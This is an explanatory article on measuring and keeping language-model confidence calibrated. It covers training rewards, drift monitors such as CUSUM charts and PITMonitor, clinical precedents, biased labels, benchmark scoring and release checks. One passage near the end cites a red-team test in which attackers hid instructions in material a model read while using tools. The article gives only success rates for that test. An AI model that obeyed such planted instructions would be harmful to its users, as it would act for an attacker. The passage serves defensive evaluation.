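PPO-M lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 combinations of model, prompt style and dataset, and PPO-C lowered it in all 24. For Llama 3 8B answering common-sense questions directly, ECE was 0.173 with ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C, while accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

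The ranking improved less reliably. In Leng and colleagues' tables, the AUROC rose in only 13 of the 24 cases with PPO-M and 16 with PPO-C, although they describe it as consistently higher. Many confidences also remained far from accurate. On questions about common misconceptions, the same Llama model still had an ECE of 0.399 with PPO-M and 0.349 with PPO-C.

PPO-C's formula may limit it. The extra reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model maximizes it by stating 100% whenever the expected reward is above average and 0% otherwise. The 0/1 reward creates the same all-or-nothing incentive. PPO-C's reward also depends on the reward model's score for a reply, which is only indirectly related to whether the reply is true.

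Leng and colleagues extended PPO-M's idea to DPO by adding the same comparisons between high and low scores to the usual loss. For Mistral 7B, this lowered ECE on common-sense questions from 0.177 to 0.051. But on a set of science questions, ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.097 when the model answered directly.

### Rewarding accurate confidence with a scoring rule

Where a program can check the answers, the reward can include a proper scoring rule, which removes the all-or-nothing incentive. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this approach reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q with each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

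c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the best confidence is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

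Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails here because it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than the best available one. Suppose the best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving it with 50% confidence scores an expected 0.5 for correctness minus a log penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy prediction task. With the log penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

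### Training the answer token separately

RLCR trains stated confidence. To train token confidence, Yaldiz and colleagues add a separate loss to GRPO that acts only on the token containing the final answer. The loss pushes that token's probability towards 1 if the answer is right, and pushes all the permitted answers towards equal probability if it is wrong. GRPO trains the rest of the text as before. The target for a wrong answer is never below an equal share, because otherwise the model might reason its way to one answer and then write another.

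The new loss gave lower ECE than ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test, by up to 8.4 points. Accuracy rose in eight combinations and fell in four, by at most 2.7 points. SFT had lower ECE than the new loss in nine of the 12, but it was usually less accurate.

The targets leave some overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses among K options, is right with probability p, and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The average target for its chosen answer is p + (1 − p)/K, which exceeds its accuracy by (1 − p)/K. For a content filter with two labels and 88.5% accuracy, the excess is 5.8 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter model's measured ECE on OpenAI's moderation set was 7.1 points, so the targets could account for much of the remaining miscalibration.

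### Separating reasoning from confidence

RLCR gives the whole reply one reward, so penalizing a poor confidence statement can also discourage the correct reasoning before it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in an overconfident model. If the model tends to be more confident when it is right, training that raises accuracy also raises confidence, while calibration requires confidence to fall.

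Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) trains a model to write its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. It samples eight attempts at each question. The usual 0/1 reward trains only the reasoning and answer. A separate reward trains only the confidence statement and equals minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the share of the eight attempts that were right and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With equal weights and six of eight attempts right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

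Ma and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, averaging over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO | Token | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which is good evidence that the separation matters.

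The evidence that RLCR sacrifices accuracy is weaker. Ma and colleagues emphasize a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, but that competition has only 30 problems. On three of the five sets, RLCR was more accurate than the GRPO model that also stated its confidence, and the average difference was 0.9 points. RLCR did lose 1 to 5 points of accuracy on each of the three programming tests.

They also conclude that corrections after training aren't enough, because the separate classifier barely helped. That classifier was a small neural network that predicted correctness from statistics of the token probabilities. The comparison didn't include temperature or logistic scaling, so the classifier's failure is little evidence about whether those methods work.

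DCPO's confidence reward has a theoretical flaw. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the model's success rate, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and the reward uses absolute distance, which isn't one. In the example with six right attempts out of eight, a model that can't tell which attempts are right minimizes its average distance by always stating the more common target, 0.875. Minimizing squared distance would instead give the true rate, 0.75. The measured ECE was low anyway, perhaps because the model could partly tell its right attempts from its wrong ones.

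### Checking the repaired model

Every method that changes the weights, including CaOPD, the corrected form of distillation, creates a new version that the developer has to compare with the old one on paired questions, because the repair may work on the questions used for training and do damage elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues also tested label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 100% for the correct option. It lowered the Llama model's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.121 to 0.101, but accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. When GPT-4 compared general chat replies, the CFT models won between 46% and 62% of the time against the originals, so the repair had little effect on some models' replies and a noticeable effect on others'.

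A model trained for calibration may still need a map. DCPO's ECE was 0.049 on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, and 0.188 on the much harder 2024 AIME. A developer should settle the weights and the prompt first, then fit the map, and only then choose acceptance thresholds and conformal cut-offs, because each step depends on the confidences from the previous one. The map, thresholds and cut-offs all need refitting after any further training.

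## Monitoring calibration between updates

Testing at each update covers only the changes that the operator knows about. Users may start to ask harder questions, and a provider may change the weights behind a model name without announcing it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists document retrieval, connected tools and refusal rules as possible sources of drift. A system in use can lose calibration over time (calibration drift) even when nobody changes anything. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes how a model's medical knowledge goes out of date, which can lead to confident but wrong answers.

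Operators can rerun the audit set on a schedule to detect changes in the model or its settings. They can also grade a sample of live answers to detect whether calibration has changed because users are asking different questions.

Guan and colleagues cite an early example in which GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of these differences may be ordinary randomness between runs, so monitoring needs a rule for distinguishing drift from that randomness.

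### False alarms from repeated tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that the evaluator looks at the data once. An operator who runs one every day at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, even if calibration never changes. If the daily checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

If calibration is tested every day at the 5% level on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 90 days is 99%. Checks on a rolling window share much of their data, which lowers this chance, but false alarms can still be very common. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem for a language model that grades another model's answers. Each time a new score arrived, Li ran a test at the 5% level comparing the grader's scores with human labels on a rolling window. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams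 in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

Using a stricter level for each test solves the problem only for a fixed period. Thirty tests at about 0.17% each keep the total risk for a month at or below 5%, but the next month can add another 5%. Operators can instead lower the level over time. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) includes a schedule that gives test number t a level of α/(t(t + 1)). These levels never add up to more than α, however long the monitoring lasts. But with α = 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the thirtieth only about 0.005%, so later tests need very strong evidence.

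Sequential methods accumulate evidence across answers instead of starting a new test each day. Some set how often false alarms occur, and others limit the chance that one ever occurs.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts come from industrial quality control. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2026), Franck, Driscoll and colleagues adapt them to calibration. Their chart needs only the model's confidence and the outcome for each case, so an operator can use it with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

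The operator first chooses a kind of miscalibration to look for. If x is the model's confidence, the alternative is

g(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ).

This multiplies the log odds by γ and adds log δ, as logistic scaling does. Suppose δ = 1 and γ = 1/2. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, whose square root is 3 to 1, so the alternative is 0.75. Each graded answer then contributes

W = log(probability of the outcome under the alternative / probability under the model's confidence)

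to a running sum that never drops below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t).

When the model states 0.9 confidence, a wrong answer adds log(0.25/0.10), or about 0.92, to the sum, and a right answer adds log(0.75/0.90), or about −0.18. If the sum starts at zero and the answers are wrong, right, right and wrong, it goes to 0.92, 0.73, 0.55 and then 1.47.

If accuracy is 90%, the average change per answer is 0.9 × (−0.18) + 0.1 × 0.92 = −0.07, so the sum keeps drifting back to zero. At 75% accuracy the average change is +0.09, and the sum climbs. The average change is zero at an accuracy of about 83%, so this chart is poor at detecting a drop from 90% to 85%. An operator who needs to detect such a small drop should choose an alternative accuracy closer to 90%.

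The choice of alternative also determines which answers affect the sum. With γ = 1/2 and δ = 1, an answer given with 50% confidence leaves the sum unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. Setting δ = 1/2 and γ = 1 halves the odds at every confidence level, so 0.5 becomes 0.33 and 0.9 becomes 0.82. This alternative is better suited to a model that may become overconfident across the whole scale.

The software sets the alarm limit by simulation. At each step, it draws thousands of possible outcomes, assuming the model's confidence is correct, and updates a simulated sum for each. It then sets the limit so that a small share of these sums, α, exceeds it. Only the sums below the limit continue to the next step. This keeps the false-alarm rate near α per step even when the mix of confidences changes.

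With α = 0.005, a calibrated model should trigger an alarm about once in 200 steps. In Franck and colleagues' simulations, the average wait for an alarm was 205 to 234 steps when predictions were calibrated, and 14 to 43 steps when the true odds were double, half, the square or the square root of the predicted odds. If an operator grades 1,000 answers a day, counts each as a step and restarts the chart after every alarm, α = 0.005 would give about five false alarms a day, and α = 0.00001 would give about one every 100 days.

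Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a network that classifies photographs as vehicles or animals. They left birds and planes out of its training, recalibrated it, and monitored its predictions on 7,500 further images. Birds and planes were absent from the first 3,500 images and made up half of the rest. With α = 0.00001, the chart raised its alarm at image 3,533.

That chart used γ = 1/2. A chart with δ = 2 also detected the change, but charts with δ = 1/2 and γ = 2 missed it. Running several charts reduces the risk of choosing the wrong alternative but increases the number of false alarms. The tests also favour the method somewhat, because the alternative always matched the true change in the simulations and the new subjects arrived all at once in the image test. Franck and colleagues expect a slower alarm when new subjects appear only occasionally.

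### Monitors that stay valid at every look

An anytime-valid monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents one called PITMonitor, which works like a series of bets that the predictions' errors have changed.

It starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the model gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If a model predicts a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, and the outcome is 22, the PIT is 0.84. A calibrated model's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each new PIT, the monitor does the following:

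1. It ranks the PIT among all those so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Dividing the rank by the number of values, with a small random adjustment, gives a number p spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. It bets on where p will fall, using the earlier values of p. Suppose four equal bins hold 10, 10, 10 and 30 earlier values. The bet returns 2 for each unit staked if p falls in the last bin and 0.67 otherwise. If all four bins are equally likely, the average return is 1, so the bet is fair.
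3. It updates its wealth by M_t = e_t(M_{t−1} + w_t), where e_t is the return on the bet and w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) is a fresh stake.
4. It raises an alarm if M_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

Wealth starts at zero. If it is 0.60 after two steps and the third bet doubles the amount staked, the new wealth is 2 × (0.60 + 1/12), or 1.37, where 1/12 is the fresh stake. Fresh stakes are added because nobody knows in advance when a change will come, and losses during a long stable period could otherwise leave too little wealth for later bets.

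The stakes add up to 1, and fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above the amount staked. If wealth reached 20 in more than 5% of stable streams, a gambler who stopped there would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible. So the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 in a stable stream is at most 5%.

The guarantee makes late changes harder to detect. The stake added at step 1,000 is about one millionth, so that stake alone would have to grow about 20 million-fold to trigger an alarm.

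Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 synthetic streams, each with 2,500 values before a change and 2,500 after. The table compares the monitor with ADWIN, an older method that adjusts the length of its comparison window. Each delay is the average number of values between the change and the alarm.

| Monitor | False alarms | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, spreading local change |
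|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

In every scenario, PITMonitor detected the change in all streams without an earlier false alarm, which were 96.2% of the total. ADWIN did better on every measure in the table, but its false-alarm rate applies only to the 2,500 stable values in this test, and it has no false-alarm guarantee for an unlimited stream. Because ADWIN tracks prediction errors, it could also miss a rise in confidence that leaves accuracy unchanged.

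When Farran ran the Page–Hinkley test, it raised false alarms in 99.6% of streams. Franck and colleagues describe this test as mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM chart. Farran used a software library's default settings, so the result mainly shows how much a CUSUM depends on a suitable alarm limit.

All these tests used a network that predicts a number, so the results don't show how well PITMonitor works on right-or-wrong answers. The signal also fades after a change, because the new values join the ranking and are increasingly compared with each other. A small change after a long stable period may never trigger an alarm.

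PITMonitor also compares the model only with its own past. If a model stays overconfident by 20 points from the first day, the monitor treats that as normal. An improvement in calibration, however, can set off an alarm. Operators therefore need to test calibration before they start monitoring, and to check after an alarm whether calibration improved or worsened.

Franck and colleagues' ratios could serve as bets that test calibration directly. When the model's confidence is 0.9 and the alternative is 0.75, the bet returns 2.5 for a wrong answer and 0.83 for a right one. If the model is calibrated, the average return is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83 = 1, so the bet is fair and the same guarantee applies. If accuracy is instead 75%, a stake of 1 takes about 33 graded answers to grow to 20, and a stake added at step 1,000 takes about 180 answers. Neither study tests this combination.

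### The record from clinical models

Hospitals have used risk models for decades, so medicine has the longest record of calibration drift. EuroSCORE, a model from 1999, estimates the risk of death after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* compares EuroSCORE's predictions with actual deaths for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted 5.6% mortality and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died. The formula hadn't changed, so predicted mortality must have risen because patients' recorded risk factors worsened.

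*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a revised EuroSCORE appeared about 13 years after the original. QRISK, a British model of heart attack and stroke risk, is updated every year.

Covid-19 caused much faster drift. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built in spring 2020 to predict whether a patient will survive for 28 days. Its integrated calibration index, the average distance between the predicted probabilities and a smoothed curve of actual outcomes, rose from 0.047 in the first validation to 0.119 over the next two years. AUROC changed little, from 0.772 to 0.758. Survival had risen from 77% to 89%, so a model that still predicted the old rate would be about 12 points too low. The first validation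 covered one hospital and the later one all 12, which may account for part of the difference.

Levy and colleagues then checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time, and corrected the model whenever the index exceeded 0.03. Logistic scaling brought the overall index down to 0.016. Changing only its intercept b, which shifts all log odds equally, gave 0.021. A fixed limit such as 0.03 doesn't control false alarms over repeated checks, but an unnecessary correction does less harm here than an unnecessary shutdown would.

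Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter brought about 456 patients and 60 deaths. These are the results with quarterly updates on only the latest quarter's data:

| Strategy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 |
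| Adjust the intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Refit all 15 parameters | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Refitting the whole model on so little data was no better than leaving it alone, and it made the ranking worse. When Schnellinger and colleagues instead updated every two years, using all the data from that period, the refitted model's Brier score improved to 0.114. Simple recalibration also scored 0.114 on that schedule, so recalibrating more often brought only a small further gain.

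Adjusting the intercept is enough only if the slope, the number a that multiplies the log odds, hasn't changed. In a study of mortgages that borrowers repay early, Xu separates the slope from the intercept by looking at which loans they repay, given the total number repaid. The same idea applies to answers. Suppose a model gives two answers, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and exactly one is right. Any change in the intercept multiplies both answers' odds equally, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The odds that the first answer is the right one are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1, if the slope is 1, and about 2.4 to 1 if the slope is 1/2.

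From 2016 to 2025, Xu's monitor of the overall level raised alarms both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The main test, which checks whether the slope is below a set limit, raised none. A separate rule that looks for any change in slope raised alarms for both models, so the slope had changed as well as the level. Xu also found that simulations with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUROC from 2004 to 2015, and 70% afterwards. Much of the monthly variation on a dashboard may therefore have nothing to do with the model.

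Language models also need calibration checks separate from AUROC, and small corrections are still preferable when labels are scarce. However, their calibration is less likely to drift gradually. A clinical formula stays fixed while patients and treatments change, usually slowly, but a provider can replace a language model between one request and the next. Sliding windows are slow to reflect such a replacement. If the new model is overconfident by 10 points more than the old one, a window of 2,000 answers with 500 from the new model will show a rise of only 2.5 points.

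Outcomes are also harder to determine for language models, because someone has to judge whether a free-form answer is right, whereas hospitals record deaths reliably. A hospital can refit its own model, while customers of a commercial language model can usually change only the prompt, the recalibration map and the thresholds.

### Late, missing and selective labels

Calibration on new cases can't be checked until their labels are available. Levy and colleagues had to wait 28 days for each patient's outcome, so they delayed their simulated updates to match. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the transplant model each quarter and tested it on the next quarter's patients, although in practice the outcomes would have taken a year to arrive. They acknowledge that their design is retrospective, and Levy and colleagues found that designs of this kind give overly optimistic results.

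Labels that arrive at different speeds can also create false drift. If users report wrong answers within two days but confirm right ones only after a month, the newest labelled answers will be mostly wrong. An operator can avoid this by waiting a fixed time after each day and then scoring all of that day's answers together.

Users' reports are also a biased sample. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 are right. If users rate 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the operator receives 45 positive ratings and 40 negative ones. Accuracy then appears to be 53%, and a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by 37 percentage points.

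Having staff check only low-confidence answers causes a different problem, because nobody labels the answers that the system accepts automatically. Jenkins and colleagues note that a model in use can also alter the data later used to measure its performance. If reviewers correct an answer and the log keeps only the corrected version, the model's low-confidence answers will look more accurate than they were.

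The remedy is to sample answers at random with known probabilities and weight each graded answer by one over its probability of being sampled. Suppose staff grade all 200 low-confidence answers and find 120 correct, then grade a random 5% of the 800 high-confidence answers and find 36 of 40 correct. Each of those 40 represents 20 answers, so the estimated accuracy is (120 + 36 × 20)/1,000, or 84%. Without the weights, the estimate would be (120 + 36)/240, or 65%.

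Li reduces the cost of monitoring answer quality by having a cheap model grade every answer and a more expensive one grade a random sample, drawn with known probabilities. The sampling rate can rise with the monitor's wealth, which measures the accumulated evidence of a decline. For example, if the lowest rate is 10% and the wealth is halfway to the alarm limit, the rate becomes 55%. The false-alarm guarantee remains valid because the rate depends only on past results.

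Cheaper sampling misses some changes. With a fixed sampling rate of 30%, Li's monitor cost 43% as much as grading everything with the expensive model, but in 28% of runs it missed a decline confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected that decline at sampling rates of 10% to 30%.

The grader can drift too, so Li adds an anchor set of answers with fixed human labels, which the current grader rescores at regular intervals. A change in the monitored system can't affect these scores, so a shift in them suggests that the grader has changed. If the anchor alarm comes before the main one, or within a set number of answers after it, Li attributes the change to the grader.

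The anchors detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the grader a stricter prompt, the rule identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The rule can't show that the system and the grader have both changed, because it attributes the change to the grader whenever the two alarms come close together. Li monitored quality scores, but an anchor set could also be useful for monitoring calibration when a model is the grader.

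### What estimates without labels assume

Without labels, an operator can still track average confidence and the share of answers above a confidence threshold. A change in either is a reason to investigate. But these figures won't reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% if the model's stated confidence stays at 90%. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues more generally that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs, but detecting a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers requires labels.

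Label-free methods rely on assumptions instead of new labels. Importance weighting gives old labelled cases more weight if they resemble current ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method assumes the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. For a language model, the old labels must also still describe how often the current version is right. The method can therefore handle a shift from billing questions to legal ones, but it fails if the provider has replaced the model.

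Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, which is circular when the aim is to check that confidence. If an operator uses average confidence to estimate accuracy, the gap between them is zero by construction. A correction fitted on old labels avoids this, but it assumes that the old relation between confidence and accuracy still holds. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own method, MOVAL, makes this assumption. The paper found that the old calibration remained informative when medical images came from a new scanner or site, but it recommends labelling a small sample when the shift may be more severe.

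*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines both kinds of evidence. Its method tracks gradual changes in the inputs without labels, then requests labels for the cases that add most to the uncertainty of its estimate. An operator shouldn't add those labels directly to a calibration chart, because the method selects unusual cases instead of a random sample.

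## Calibration checks in release decisions, reporting and regulation

Tests and monitors protect users only if someone acts on the results. A developer can publish calibration figures and hold back a model that fails, a customer can refuse to switch to the new version, and a regulator can demand evidence after a change. So far, developers rarely publish calibration figures, and the main official texts on AI updates refer to accuracy or general performance rather than calibration specifically.

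### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families. Three were commercial (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and six had downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. Every developer reported results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reported calibration results, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4 in 2023. The researchers call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

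Some newer documents report how often a model is wrong or declines to answer. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither measure uses the model's confidence. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects, without web access, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined.

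Error and abstention rates can't show whether a model is calibrated. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. It is right on 75% of the questions it answers. Its average confidence on those could be 75%, which matches its accuracy, or 98%, which is 23 points too high, and the published accuracy, error and abstention rates would be the same. A fall in errors after an update doesn't show that calibration has held either, because confidence may have risen faster than accuracy.

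Customers can't reliably track a model's history by comparing successive system cards. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with later ones because graders, datasets and policies change. It also revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after publication because the original runs had been misconfigured. A published calibration figure would need the exact model version, date and settings beside it.

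### A calibration column in every results table

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score and that the major leaderboards add a column for it. They also want reviewers of research papers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, comparable to leaving out basic training settings.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the obstacle to reporting calibration is convention, since most current benchmarks already mark answers as right or wrong and only a confidence score has to be added. Machine translation researchers have had suitable scores for years, from systems that predict the quality of a translation without a reference text, but they seldom report these predictions as a property of the translation model. For open-ended text, where many answers are acceptable, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that researchers still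 need to define both confidence and correctness.

The proposal takes little effort for multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests, but ECE figures alone could mislead. ECE can change a great deal with the prompt and the choice of confidence signal, so two developers' figures would be comparable only if both had used the same prompt and signal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to name the signal, and they want standard prompts for stated confidence. Developers might also start to optimize for ECE, and a low ECE alone doesn't mean that confidence helps users find errors. The table should therefore also include the Brier score or AUROC.

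### Changing how benchmarks score guesses

A second proposal changes the main score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but never lose one, so declining is never the best choice. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale and may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

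This can distort the choice between two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy and would have ranked higher on an accuracy leaderboard.

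The remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since that would put the threshold at two thirds.)

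Kalai and colleagues tested whether this scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
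| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every model's score under the stated penalty. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that without a stated penalty, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9% and lowered accuracy by 10 points.

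Most of this reversal comes from the penalty, whether or not the prompt mentions it. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without stating it in the prompt, the safeguard again improved all four scores. Even without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, because the models could adjust how often they declined.

The same test can reveal overconfidence without asking the model for a percentage. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. A calibrated model that followed the instruction would have answered only when its chance of being right was above 75%, so more than 75% of its answers would have been right.

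*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls the desired property behavioural calibration. An evaluator could check whether an update changed it by running the old and new versions at several thresholds and comparing how many questions they answer and how many of those answers are right. The check covers only the decision to answer, so a model could pass it while stating badly calibrated percentages. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold, and a model that declines sensibly when told the penalty may not decline sensibly in ordinary use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible, and a benchmark could adopt both.

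### A release check, step by step

An organization can turn the before-and-after comparison into a condition of release:

1. List the changes that trigger the check, and give every update an owner who must report them.
2. Run the old and new versions on the audit set and on a sample of recent questions.
3. Before seeing any results, write down the confidence signal, the score, the largest acceptable deterioration and the groups of questions that must pass separately.
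4. Name the person who decides, who should not be the person who made the update.
5. Agree in advance what happens if the update fails.

The first step can follow a published protocol for a related task. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for researchers who use language models to label business texts such as investor pitches and company reports. Under its protocol, researchers rerun an audit set when the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change. Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each weight, which a hosting company may reduce to save memory. For a calibration check, changes to the system prompt, answer format, search tools or grader should also trigger a rerun.

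Camuffo and colleagues report that choices such as prompt wording and model selection shifted labels by 12 to 85 percentage points in their demonstrations. Their protocol therefore specifies how many prompts, models and repeated samples to use and how to combine the results, partly to stop researchers from trying prompts until they get the result they want. A team with a release date is similarly tempted to change the bins or the confidence prompt until the update passes, and fixing these choices in advance removes that temptation. The protocol is designed to make labels reliable, so teams still need to compare confidence with accuracy.

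The response to a failure should depend on what has gone wrong:

| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| Calibration within the margin, ranking unchanged | Release, and keep the outputs for the next comparison |
| Calibration outside the margin, ranking unchanged | Refit the recalibration map, choose new thresholds and test again on unused questions |
| Ranking clearly worse | Keep the old version, or delay until a different confidence signal or further training passes |
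| Too few answers to decide | Label more, or release with a person reviewing the answers that the program would have accepted |

Refitting comes first because it takes the least time and leaves the answers unchanged. Returning to the old version can sacrifice other improvements. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material that the model read while using tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who went back to Sol because of a calibration problem that refitting could fix would take on a much higher risk from such attacks.

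A developer can realistically delay deployment until a model passes a test. As a precedent, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before its own staff could use them broadly as coding agents. A developer could require calibration tests in the same way.

### Developers and customers

A developer can measure calibration at several checkpoints during training, find the stage that made it worse and change the reward or the data. It has the token probabilities and can keep the old weights indefinitely. But it doesn't know every customer's questions, prompts and thresholds, so a model that passes the developer's check can still fail in a particular application.

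A customer with only API access knows the application but has fewer remedies. It can request a dated version, measure stated confidence or agreement between samples, refit its own calibration map, edit its prompt, change its thresholds or switch suppliers. It can return to the old version only while the provider still offers it, so it should check calibration as soon as a new version appears. It should also rerun the check on a schedule to catch unannounced changes.

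Developers could help by announcing changes to weights, precision and default settings, and by keeping the old and new versions available together for a fixed period. Each customer could then run a paired test on its own questions, even if the developer published no calibration figures.

### When the labels are worth their cost

Labels cost money, and the check is worth that money only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose a program accepts 2,000 answers a week without review. One update in ten lowers the accuracy of accepted answers by 5 points without lowering their confidence, and users' complaints reveal the problem after eight weeks. Such an update lets through

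2,000 × 8 × 0.05 = 800

extra wrong answers, or 80 per update on average. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the problem would prevent 64 of them.

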